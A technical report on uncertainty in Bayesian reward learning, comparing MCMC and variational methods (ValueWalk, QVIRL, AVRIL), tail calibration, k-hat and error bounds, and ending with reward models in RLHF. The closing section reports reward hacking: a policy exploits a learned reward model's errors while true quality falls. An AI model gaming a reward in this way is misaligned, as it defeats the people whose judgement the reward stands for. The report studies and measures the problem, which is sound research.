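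In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) warn that a severe mismatch between simulator and reality can make a posterior biased or overconfident. Their method corrects the posterior using a small set of accurate observations for which the true parameters are known. For reward learning, a tester could obtain similar data by telling people which reward to pursue and recording their demonstrations. However, people might not pursue an assigned goal the way they pursue their own.

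The simulation also has to include every step that adds uncertainty. In *Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration*, Villejo, Martino and colleagues (2025) studied analyses that first estimate one quantity across a region, such as humidity, then relate it to another, such as dengue cases. Using SBC, they found that treating the humidity estimate as exact made the uncertainty in the second stage too small.

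Bayesian REX similarly treats its learned features as exact. If the simulated true rewards used the same frozen features, the ranks could be uniform even though the bound ignored all uncertainty about the features. To expose this error, the tester would have to simulate true rewards that the frozen features can't represent exactly and train a new network for every simulated problem.

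## Variational reward posteriors compared with MCMC

Variational inference often takes minutes where MCMC takes hours, because it uses optimisation to fit a simple distribution to the reward posterior instead of exploring the posterior step by step. R-hat and effective sample size don't measure how well this distribution fits the posterior. On problems small enough for both methods, comparing its draws with MCMC draws can reveal a poor fit.

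*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) compared two variational methods with MCMC in 100 grid worlds. The better variational method gave intervals that contained the true rewards about as often as they should. But policies that relied on the tail of its posterior did clearly worse than policies that relied on the MCMC draws.

### From Q-values back to rewards

All three methods in the comparison use the Bellman equation, which links rewards to optimal Q-values:

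$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state that follows. Computing rewards from Q-values therefore takes only a subtraction, while the reverse requires solving a planning problem.

ValueWalk, the MCMC method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore runs its chain through the space of Q-values:

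1. Propose new Q-values by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
2. Convert them to rewards with the Bellman equation.
3. Calculate the prior from the rewards and the likelihood from the Q-values, and multiply the two, with a correction for the change of variables.
4. Accept or reject the Q-values and the rewards together.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a smooth function, so ValueWalk replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average that gives better actions much more weight. This alters the posterior slightly. Bajgar and colleagues proved that if the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, a condition that keeps its target distribution unchanged, then so does the resulting chain over rewards. Convergence to the reward posterior also requires that the chain can reach every part of it, which the proof assumes. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes.

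### Why AVRIL misjudges the spread

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AVRIL to avoid both the planning problem and the long chain. It trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other gives a single Q-function. For each demonstrated step, the training objective adds up three terms:

$$\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q(\hat r), \qquad \hat r = Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$$

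The first term favours Q-values that predict the demonstrated action. The KL divergence term keeps the fitted reward distribution q close to the prior p. The last term favours agreement between the networks by making the reward r̂ implied by the Q-function likely under q, and λ sets the weight of this term. Chan and van der Schaar call the joint fit "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward function and can't represent a distribution of them.

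In the exact posterior, the Q-values fully determine the rewards through the Bellman equation, so all the uncertainty about rewards comes from uncertainty about Q-values. AVRIL loses this uncertainty because it has only one Q-function, which implies one reward for each step. The only spread left in its reward posterior comes from how far the last term of its objective lets rewards deviate from those implied values.

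A short calculation, which is not in either paper, gives the size of that slack. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and r̂ is also 0. The part of the objective that depends on the fitted variance σ² is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\log \sigma^2$$

which is highest at σ² = 1 − λ. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear. Both the KL term and the agreement term count each demonstrated step once, so observing the same step a thousand times leaves the variance unchanged. At λ = 1 or above, the variance collapses to zero. The fitted mean is wrong too when r̂ differs from the prior mean. With r̂ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best fit has a mean of only 0.40 and a variance of 0.74.

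The QVIRL paper reports both problems in a nine-state world, using a version of AVRIL adapted to use the known transition probabilities in every state. At λ = 0.2, the fitted standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where the MCMC draws had standard deviations between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, nearly all the distributions collapsed, and at λ = 0.1 they returned to the prior. The calculation above may explain why these changes occurred over a narrow range of λ. If the objective counts the KL term once per state but the agreement term once for each of five actions, the collapse should begin at λ = 1/5.

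Chan and van der Schaar did not compare AVRIL with an MCMC posterior. In their grid world, the standard deviation of AVRIL's posterior was highest where the demonstrator had rarely been, as it should be, but this doesn't show that the standard deviations were the right size. Their main test used intensive-care records, where AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods. A method can predict actions well with a single good Q-function, so this result is only weak evidence that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are accurate. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) has since adapted AVRIL's objective to language models.

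### A joint distribution over Q-values

QVIRL fits a distribution to the Q-values themselves, and so keeps the uncertainty that AVRIL discards. It assumes that the Q-values are jointly normal and fits their means, variances and correlations. If an action always leads to the same next state, with value V′, the variance of its reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2$$

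The correlations strongly affect the reward's standard deviation. If Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 3 and γ is 0.9, the reward's standard deviation is 4.0 when Q and V′ are uncorrelated, but only 1.3 when their correlation is 0.9.

The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of about the same mean and variance. It also approximates the average probability of each demonstrated action. QVIRL's objective differs from the standard variational one because it averages each action's probability over the fitted distribution before taking the logarithm, instead of averaging the logarithms. This penalises a wide distribution less, which may help keep QVIRL's intervals from becoming too narrow.

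The width of the reward posterior can change what a cautious agent does. In one small example, an agent chose between a shortcut through a tile with an unknown reward and a longer, known route. The shortcut was worth 8.0 on average, and the longer route 5.2. When the agent valued the unknown tile at two standard deviations below its mean, the shortcut was worth only 2.7, so the agent took the longer route. If the fitted posterior had been half as wide, the shortcut would have been worth about 5.35, and the agent would have taken it.

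### The results in 100 grid worlds

For the main comparison, the researchers generated 100 random 8 × 8 worlds. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and also used this distribution as the prior. In each world, a simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each. The researchers used 5,000 ValueWalk draws per world as the reference. To give AVRIL the best chance, they chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk in ten other worlds.

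| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| 90% intervals that contain the expert's action probability | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. If they were centred correctly, their 52.1% coverage would mean they were about 43% as wide as they should be. QVIRL's coverage is almost exactly right, but its predicted action probabilities are nearly as far from the reference as AVRIL's.

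Coverage is an easy test in these worlds because a method that simply returned the prior would pass, as in simulation-based calibration. Five short demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 states, and the posterior stays close to the prior in many of the others. The average log-density of the true rewards was −2.43 for ValueWalk and −2.44 for QVIRL, only slightly above the −2.52 that the prior would score, while AVRIL's was −7.57.

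The design also departs slightly from a calibration test because the prior didn't account for how the researchers chose terminal states, where episodes end. They made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, along with some random states, so a terminal state was more likely to have a high reward. This mismatch could explain why ValueWalk's coverage was three standard errors below 90%, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence of a sampling error.

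All three methods also assumed the correct β. A separate experiment with QVIRL combined four true values of β with four assumed ones. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it, as Brown and Niekum's results had suggested.

### Accurate intervals with a weaker tail

The researchers then used each method's posterior to choose two policies, one with the highest average return and a cautious one with the highest 10% CVaR (the average return over the worst tenth of reward functions). They evaluated all the policies on the ValueWalk draws and on the true reward. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward.

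| Policy | True reward | Average over ValueWalk draws | Worst 10% of ValueWalk draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, highest average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, highest average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, highest average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

A cautious policy should give up some average return for a better worst case. With ValueWalk's draws, caution lowered the average return by 4.4 points and raised the worst 10% by 2.2. With QVIRL's draws, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst 10% by only 0.7. QVIRL's cautious policy was guarding against the wrong reward functions, at least as judged by the reference. The researchers suggest that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less faithfully than its mean.

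Part of the 12-point gap between the two cautious policies may come from how they were scored. If the ValueWalk policy was selected and scored using the same 5,000 draws, its score is slightly too high. But it did better under the true reward too, by 75.8 to 66.9, and that comparison doesn't depend on the reference.

QVIRL can have accurate intervals and a poor tail because coverage counts every miss equally, regardless of its size or direction. Many posteriors in the nine-state world had a longer tail towards low rewards, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. A 90% interval would still have perfect coverage if 8% of true rewards fell below it and 2% above it, but a lower bound on return would fail too often.

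Each interval also describes only one state, whereas a policy's return adds up rewards from many states. Suppose ten rewards each have a standard deviation of 3. Their sum has a standard deviation of 9.5 if they are independent and 22.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, but the ten separate intervals are the same in both cases. Testing a safety bound would require checking how often the true regret exceeded the 0.95-VaR, which the researchers didn't report.

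### Checks on the reference sampler

These conclusions depend on ValueWalk, which the 2026 paper describes as sampling from the true posterior. The paper doesn't report the number of chains, R-hat or effective sample size for the 5,000 draws in each world. If the chains had missed a region of bad rewards, QVIRL would have looked worse if it included that region and better if it also missed it.

The published evidence for ValueWalk comes mainly from the nine-state world in the 2024 paper, which has nine unknown rewards. The larger worlds in the 2026 comparison have 64. In the nine-state world, R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward, and ValueWalk's draws agreed with PolicyWalk's. Agreement between two samplers that move in different ways is stronger evidence than agreement between chains of the same sampler. But the comparison used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap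 between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 independent draws from ValueWalk, that gap must be at least 4.3 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A sampler that missed 4% of the posterior would usually pass, even if its 95% bound was badly wrong.

*posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public database of statistical models, sets a stricter standard for reference draws. It requires at least 10,000 draws, an R-hat below 1.01 for every parameter and an average correlation below 0.05 between successive draws. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs must also have no divergent transitions, which are steps where the simulated path becomes inaccurate and the chain may be failing to enter a sharply curved region. This check would be useful for ValueWalk, since Bajgar and colleagues found a sharp edge in the joint posterior of two rewards. Magnusson and colleagues also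 recommend verifying MCMC references, for example by simulation-based calibration.

Better checks would have been practical. At the speeds Bajgar and colleagues measured in 2024, ValueWalk would take about an hour to produce 5,000 effective draws in a world of this size. Computing R-hat and the effective sample size from existing chains takes almost no time.

The group's studies of active learning, where the learner chooses which demonstrations to request, used much shorter chains, in one case 200 draws thinned to 50. Fifty draws can be enough to choose a useful demonstration, but they are too few for a 95% bound. Both *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* report that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable for choosing demonstrations, but neither gives figures. The 2026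 results support that judgement. Over 30 requests, learning with QVIRL nearly matched learning with ValueWalk, while learning with AVRIL stopped improving after ten.

ValueWalk also isn't suitable for every small problem. In the earlier of the two active-learning studies, the researchers found that it didn't suit a 36-state world with only three unknown rewards, one for each type of terrain, so they used PolicyWalk instead. A likely reason is that ValueWalk moves through the values of all 36 states, and almost every combination of values implies different rewards for states of the same type.

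### Larger environments without a reference

QVIRL's main advantage is that it works where long MCMC runs are impractical. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and on a highway driving task, it reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. On two Atari games, it learned from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single Q-function.

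None of these tests compared QVIRL's intervals or tail with a reference, and high returns don't require good uncertainty estimates. IQ-Learn, which has no reward posterior, did slightly better than QVIRL on Atari.

Held-out expert actions provide a more direct check, and QVIRL predicted them worse than uniform guessing would. Its average log-likelihood was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, while giving each of the six actions in either game the same probability would score −1.79. This suggests that QVIRL was often confidently wrong. The other methods scored much lower still, partly because they used a single set of Q-values instead of averaging over uncertainty.

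There is another reason the good coverage in grid worlds may not carry over to larger environments. In grid worlds, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between fitting the demonstrations and staying close to the prior. In the larger environments, QVIRL trains on small batches and needs an extra setting for the weight of the KL term. In standard variational inference, halving this weight has the same effect as counting every demonstration twice, so the setting changes the width of the posterior. The researchers also matched the prior's initial width to the size of the rewards in each task, which someone with an unknown reward function couldn't do.

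ValueWalk could in principle serve as a reference for Lunar Lander, since Bajgar and colleagues ran it on that task in 2024. But there it samples the weights of a neural network, and the paper reports no convergence diagnostics. Magnusson and colleagues name Bayesian neural networks among the posteriors for which they couldn't provide reference draws.

Simulation-based calibration would not need a reference, and QVIRL is fast enough to make it practical. Outside Atari, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Detecting a doubled failure rate in a 95% bound would require 171 simulated problems, which would take 6 to 43 hours, plus the time to train a new simulated expert for each reward function.

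## Why variational approximations can lose the tail

In the grid-world comparison, QVIRL's intervals were accurate, but its tail was weaker than MCMC's. Many variational methods have this weakness, partly because the quantity they minimise hardly changes when the approximation leaves out a small part of the posterior. That part may contain the reward functions with the highest regret.

### What the usual objective penalises

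Let p be the reward posterior and q the simpler distribution that replaces it. Most variational methods choose the q with the lowest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(R)\,\log\frac{q(R)}{p(R)}\,dR$$

The divergence is an average over q, so it rises steeply if q puts probability where p has very little, because the ratio q/p is huge there. A region that q leaves out contributes nothing to the integral, even if p has some probability there. Leaving it out raises the divergence only because q is then slightly too high everywhere else.

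For example, suppose q matches the posterior except that it omits the 5% of reward functions with the highest regrets. The divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If q instead has 5% of its probability in a region where the posterior has only one millionth, the divergence is about 0.49, nearly ten times as high. The first error makes a 95% bound fail about twice as often as it should, while the second could at worst make it too cautious.

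Reversing the order of p and q would give the first error an infinite penalty. But KL(p‖q) is an average over the posterior, which is hard to sample from. Estimating KL(q‖p) requires only draws from q, and the unknown P(D) adds a constant. In practice, the software maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals log P(D) minus KL(q‖p). Since log P(D) is unknown, we can't tell from the final ELBO how large the remaining divergence is.

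Separate modes make the problem worse. In the earlier example, the high-regret mode B had 10% of the posterior. A perfect fit to mode A alone has a divergence of only 0.105, but its 0.95-VaR is 0.1 instead of 5. A single normal distribution wide enough to cover both modes would usually have a much higher divergence, because it would put probability in the gap between them.

### Two correlated reward weights

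A variational approximation can lose the tail even when the posterior is a normal distribution, which has only one mode. The calculation below illustrates this and doesn't come from any of the papers.

Suppose two reward weights, w₁ and w₂, have a normal posterior with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The most common variational family, called mean-field, treats the weights as independent. If each has variance v in the approximation, the part of the divergence that depends on v is

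$$\frac{v}{0.19} - \ln v$$

which is lowest at v = 0.19. This is 1 − 0.9², the variance that one weight would have if the other were known exactly. A larger v would put probability on pairs of weights that the posterior all but rules out, such as a high w₁ with a low w₂.

A policy's regret is linear in the reward weights as long as the optimal policy doesn't change. Suppose one policy's regret is 10 plus the sum of two unknown weights, and another's is 10 plus their difference, where the 10 comes from weights that are already known.

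| Regret | Standard deviation, approximation | Standard deviation, posterior | Stated 0.95-VaR | Correct 0.95-VaR | Actual chance of exceeding the stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + w₁ + w₂ | 0.62 | 1.95 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 30% |
| 10 + w₁ − w₂ | 0.62 | 0.45 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 1% |

The mean-field approximation gives both policies the same bound. For the first policy, the tail that is supposed to hold 5% of the posterior actually holds 30%, and for the second, the bound is too cautious. Whether a mean-field bound is safe therefore depends on the policy.

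The unsafe case is likely. A correlation like this arises when the demonstrations show how the person trades one feature off against the other, but give little information about how much the two matter together. The bound then fails for policies whose regret depends on that combined importance. The problem gets worse with more weights. With 64 weights, as in Bayesian REX, and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, a policy whose regret depends on the sum of the weights would exceed the stated bound 47% of the time.

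Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would give each weight its correct variance of 1, but the first policy's regret would still exceed its bound 12% of the time because the approximation ignores the correlation. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix would fit this posterior exactly. But it needs 2,080 variances and covariances for 64 weights, and it can't represent skewness or a second mode.

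The centre of a mean-field approximation is usually much more accurate than its spread. *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes* (Han and Yang, 2019) proves for a broad class of models that, with enough data, the centre is practically the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the spread is too small. The spread shrinks further if the model has latent variables, such as an unobserved group for each demonstrator. A mean-field posterior may therefore be good enough to choose the policy with the highest average return, but not to bound that policy's regret.

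Han and Yang's remedy is to refit the approximation many times with different random weights on the observations, and to use the centres of the fits as draws. The fits can run in parallel, and the spread of the draws includes the correlations that a single fit loses, so quantiles calculated from them can be accurate when there is plenty of data. The theory doesn't cover posteriors that keep several modes no matter how much data there is. Refits that all start near the same mode may all stay there.

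### What a small divergence guarantees

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018) state in *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations* that if the divergence δ is below 1, the probability of any interval under q is within √(δ/2) of its posterior probability. The limit also applies to regret, because calculating regret from the weights can't increase the divergence. But it is useful only when δ is tiny. For the limit to guarantee that a stated 5% tail holds no more than 6% of the posterior, δ must be at most 0.0002. In the two-weight example, δ is 0.83, so the limit guarantees only that the error is at most 64 percentage points, while the actual error is 25.

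Means and variances have even less protection. The same paper gives an example with a divergence of 5 in which the mean is off by 148 of the approximation's standard deviations. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) notes that divergences in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. It also shows that the posterior variance can be any number of times larger than the approximate one even when the divergence is below 0.12, using the example of a standard normal approximation to a Student's t-distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom.

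The quantiles in that example are also wrong, but by a finite amount. About 12% of the t-distribution lies above the normal distribution's 95% quantile, and about 7% lies above its 99% quantile. The normal distribution's error is worse further into the tail, since it understates the probability by a factor of about two and a half at the 95% quantile and about seven at the 99% quantile.

To repair this, Huggins and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it depends on distance, so it is large if the approximation misses something far away. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the errors in the mean and in each standard deviation are also at most ε. Nobody can calculate the distance directly, so they bound it:

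1. Fit one approximation by minimising an upper bound on log P(D), and another by maximising the ELBO, which is a lower bound.
2. Use the gap between the two bounds to limit the divergence of the posterior from the first approximation.
3. Combine this limit with the spread of the first approximation to get a limit on the Wasserstein distance.

These limits hold for means, standard deviations and covariances. The 2018 paper also bounds the error in interval probabilities, and so in quantiles, but only if the posterior density has a known maximum. Regret often has a spike of probability at exactly zero, which violates this condition. The error in CVaR is easier to bound than the error in VaR. By a standard inequality, the error in the 0.95-CVaR of regret is at most 20 times the Wasserstein distance between the exact and approximate distributions of regret.

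In practice, these limits can rule out very large errors but are too loose to certify a 5% tail. For the eight-schools problem, after a change of variables that removed its funnel, the Wasserstein limit was 15, though the posterior's largest spread was about 10 and the actual error in the mean was 0.14. In a simple regression with a full covariance matrix, the limit was 0.39 and the actual error was 0.01.

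An estimated upper bound on log P(D) may fail to reveal that the approximation has missed a mode. In theory, the bound rises when the approximation puts too little probability on a mode. But the software estimates the bound from samples of the approximation, and if none of them lands in the mode, the estimate doesn't rise.

### Families with heavier tails

Another approach is to change the shape of q. In *Variational inference via radial transport*, Ghafourpour, Chewi and colleagues (2026) start from a normal approximation and keep its centre and correlations. They then learn how far to move each draw towards or away from the centre, which changes the overall spread and how much probability lies in the tail. For a 50-dimensional t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, this reduced the squared Wasserstein distance from 1.99 to 0.12.

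A harder test was Neal's funnel, in which a variable z has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and 25 other variables each have variance e^z. When z is low, these variables stay close to zero, and when it is high, they spread out widely. A normal approximation gives them the same spread at every z, so it fits only a narrow range of z.

| Quantity | True value | Normal approximation | With the radial step |
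|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that z is beyond ±2 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.214 |
| Average of z² | 4 | 0.27 | 2.41 |
| Average square of one other variable | 7.39 | 1.12 | 5.96 |

The normal approximation gave a probability of zero to an event that happens nearly a third of the time. The radial step recovered about two thirds of the missing probability with very little extra computation, but a bound based on it would still be too low. The method improves quantile estimates but doesn't guarantee their accuracy. It also can't add a missed mode, because it changes the distribution in the same way in every direction around one centre. The convergence theory doesn't cover that case, since it assumes a log-concave posterior, which has only one mode.

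Normalising flows are more flexible because they pass draws from a simple distribution through a learned, invertible function. In *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022) proved that this flexibility alone doesn't produce heavy tails. If the function can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, as in many popular flows, normal draws always come out with light tails. Starting from t-distributions that share the same degrees of freedom can make some tails too heavy, because it gives every direction an equally heavy tail, so Liang and colleagues learn separate degrees of freedom for each dimension.

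In a regression where one parameter had a heavy tail and the other a light one, only their version reproduced both tails. On two real data sets, they measured the ELBO and an estimate of log P(D), neither of which shows whether the quantiles were right. Their version's average ELBO was better than the normal approximation's on the eight-schools data (−58.6 against −72.1) but slightly worse on a set of diamond prices.

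Heavy-tailed flows may also be the wrong fix for reward learning. The probability of a set of demonstrated actions or preferences can't exceed 1, so the posterior density is never more than a constant times the prior density. With a uniform or normal prior, the posterior therefore can't have heavy tails. If an approximation to such a posterior loses the tail, it has more likely missed a correlation, skewness or a mode.

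A flow can represent several modes, but minimising KL(q‖p) does little to make it cover them all. Adding a missing mode that holds 10% of the posterior mass would raise the ELBO by only about 0.1. In the eight-schools experiment, the ELBO had a standard error of about 5 to 7, so an increase that small would go unnoticed.

### Importance weights and k-hat

An analyst can correct draws from q by importance weighting. Each draw gets a weight proportional to p/q, so that reward functions that are too rare under q count for more. The unknown P(D) scales all the weights equally and cancels. To get a 0.95-VaR, the analyst sorts the regrets from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until they reach 95% of the total. With the Boltzmann likelihood, each weight requires solving one planning problem, but the draws are independent and can be processed in parallel.

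A few draws may have enormous weights and dominate the result. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 190 of them for 4,000 draws, and replaces them with smoother values from the fit. The fitted shape parameter, k-hat, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The variance of the weights is finite only if the true k is below 0.5, and a k-hat above 0.7 is the method's warning that estimates are likely to be unstable.

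*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) proposed k-hat as a test of the variational approximation itself, counting values up to 0.5 as good and values up to 0.7 as just acceptable. These thresholds can be checked in the two-weight example, where k can be calculated exactly. If the weights have a positive correlation ρ, the a-th moment of p/q is finite only when aρ is below 1, so k equals ρ. In the table, the policy's regret depends on the sum of the weights.

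| Correlation, equal to k | Actual chance of exceeding the unweighted 95% bound | Draws above the correct bound, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 40 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | almost certainly none |

With a correlation of 0.9, k-hat should give a clear warning. But an approximation that barely passes the k-hat test has a 95% bound that fails 12% of the time, so passing doesn't make the unweighted bound safe. Weighting the draws can correct the quantile when k is 0.5, because 40 draws lie in the region that matters. When k is 0.7, the correction uses only about five draws, too few for a reliable bound.

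Huggins and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In a regression with two correlated coefficients, one mean-field approximation had a k-hat of only 0.34 even though it had lost the correlation. Importance weighting reduced its covariance error from 0.72 to 0.11. They recommend using k-hat to decide whether importance weighting will work, not whether the approximation is accurate without it.

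Neither k-hat nor the weights can reveal a mode that the draws never reach. Suppose q fits mode A perfectly and gives mode B practically no probability. Every draw comes from A, where p/q is constant, so all the weights are equal. K-hat is then as good as it can be, but the weighted 0.95-VaR is still 0.1 instead of 5. Neal's funnel has only one mode, but the same thing could happen there. If no draw has z beyond ±2, no weighting can give that region any probability.

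### Correcting the coverage of an interval

In December 2025, a method appeared that corrects intervals directly. Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, raise the likelihood to a power ω between 0 and 1, which flattens the posterior and widens the intervals. They choose ω separately for each quantity of interest:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. For each candidate ω, fit the approximation to the first half and use its estimate of the quantity as a stand-in for the truth.
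3. Resample the second half many times, refit the approximation each time and calculate a 95% interval.
4. Choose the ω for which the share of intervals that contain the stand-in is closest to 95%.

Liu and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the coverage approaches 95% as the amount of data grows. They applied the method to 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which are either long or short. The standard variational interval for the share of the larger group was 0.584 to 0.698, and the corrected one was 0.538 to 0.726, about 65% wider. The average duration of the long eruptions needed no correction (ω = 1), while the average waiting time for the short eruptions needed an ω of 0.127.

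Of the remedies here, this one comes closest to controlling a quantile, because the ends of an interval are quantiles. But it controls how often a two-sided interval contains the truth, and an interval with 95% coverage could have nearly all its misses on the dangerous side. For a safety bound, the analyst would have to calibrate a one-sided interval for each policy's regret. In the two-weight example with a flat prior, the policy that depends on the sum would need an ω of 0.1, but the same ω would make the other policy's bound far too conservative.

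The conditions are also hard to meet in reward learning. The observations must be independent, and the estimate must approach the true value as data accumulate. In the example with two routes to the same two doors, more observations never show which door the person prefers, so the estimate can't approach the truth. The method can't reliably detect a missed mode either, because the stand-in for the truth comes from the same kind of fit. If both halves of the data lead to the same wrong mode, the intervals will contain the stand-in and look well calibrated. Splitting five demonstrations in half would also leave very little data to fit, and Liu and Li acknowledge that splitting increases variance in small samples.

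Simulation-based calibration doesn't need such a stand-in, and it would expose a large error quickly. If a 95% bound failed 30% of the time, as in the two-weight example, the expected excess over the nominal 5% would reach three standard errors after about seven simulated problems.

### When a variational approximation is the better choice

The main argument for variational methods is their speed. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on regressions with up to 1,000 predictors and 100 training observations. Mean-field approximations were 7 to 30 times faster, but their mean squared prediction error was 3% to 90% higher. Their 95% prediction intervals were slightly too wide instead of too narrow, which the paper attributes to the prior. Full-covariance approximations, which would have solved the two-weight example, often failed to return a usable result.

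On real data the differences were larger in both directions:

| Data set | Time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Time, mean-field | Error, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Error, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topo | 3,826 s | 9.9 s | 0.00084 | 0.00087 |
| Cristalli | 423 s | 4.75 s | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Loan | 6,095 s | 202 s | 2.72 | 330.92 |

For prediction on the first two data sets, a variational method is clearly the sensible choice. On the third, it was about 30 times faster but had more than 100 times the error. The k-hat check didn't distinguish these cases, because k-hat was above 0.7 for every variational fit to the real data. Even the good results are weak evidence about a 5% tail, because prediction error depends mostly on the centre of the posterior, which mean-field approximations tend to get right.

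MCMC is the better reference only if it has run long enough to converge. On a Parkinson's disease data set, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, while the mean-field approximation scored 0.80. Poor sampling may explain the low score, but the model or the prior may also have contributed.

With a fixed computing budget, a short chain can easily give a worse bound than a variational approximation. PolicyWalk, at its speed in the 144-state grid world, would produce fewer than four effective draws in 15 minutes. Even the highest of four independent draws reaches the true 0.95 quantile only 19% of the time. If the chain hasn't left its starting region, its average will be wrong too, while an approximation fitted in the same time may at least have the right centre. In that case, a variational posterior is a reasonable way to choose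 a policy or the next question to ask the person. Bounding the policy's regret still requires a longer chain, or enough simulated problems to measure how often the approximate bound fails.

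## Uncertainty estimates in language-model reward models

Developers can seldom run a longer chain for the reward models used to train chatbots. These models can have billions of weights, and developers usually optimise them to a single best setting rather than sampling them. R-hat can't be computed without a chain. Any uncertainty estimate then depends on an approximation, and someone has to check the approximation's tail by other means.

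### How a reward model scores answers

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Its main part, the backbone, condenses a prompt and an answer into a list of features h, and a linear head computes the score w·h + b. Training uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood to raise the scores of answers that people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another language model, the policy, then learns to write answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model:

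$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and η sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β, but this report uses β for the demonstrator's rationality.) The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/η).

Optimising the score favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest score is about 2.5 too high. Training also moves the policy towards kinds of answers missing from the preference data, where errors tend to be larger.

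Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured reward hacking with a "gold" reward model, a larger model that labels the preference data and stands in for human judgement. They trained a policy with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At the policy's best point in training, the gold model scored 56% of its summaries above human-written ones, but by the end it did so for only 21%. The learned reward kept rising while the gold reward fell sharply.

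### Substitutes for a posterior

An ensemble, such as the five reward networks tested on Atari games, uses the spread of its members' scores as the uncertainty estimate. To save computation, the members can share a backbone and differ only in their heads or adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights. The members aren't draws from a posterior, and they can share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that policies still exploited spurious features when all the members agreed on them. Even 20 members would be far fewer than the 59 independent draws needed for a 5% bound with 95% confidence.

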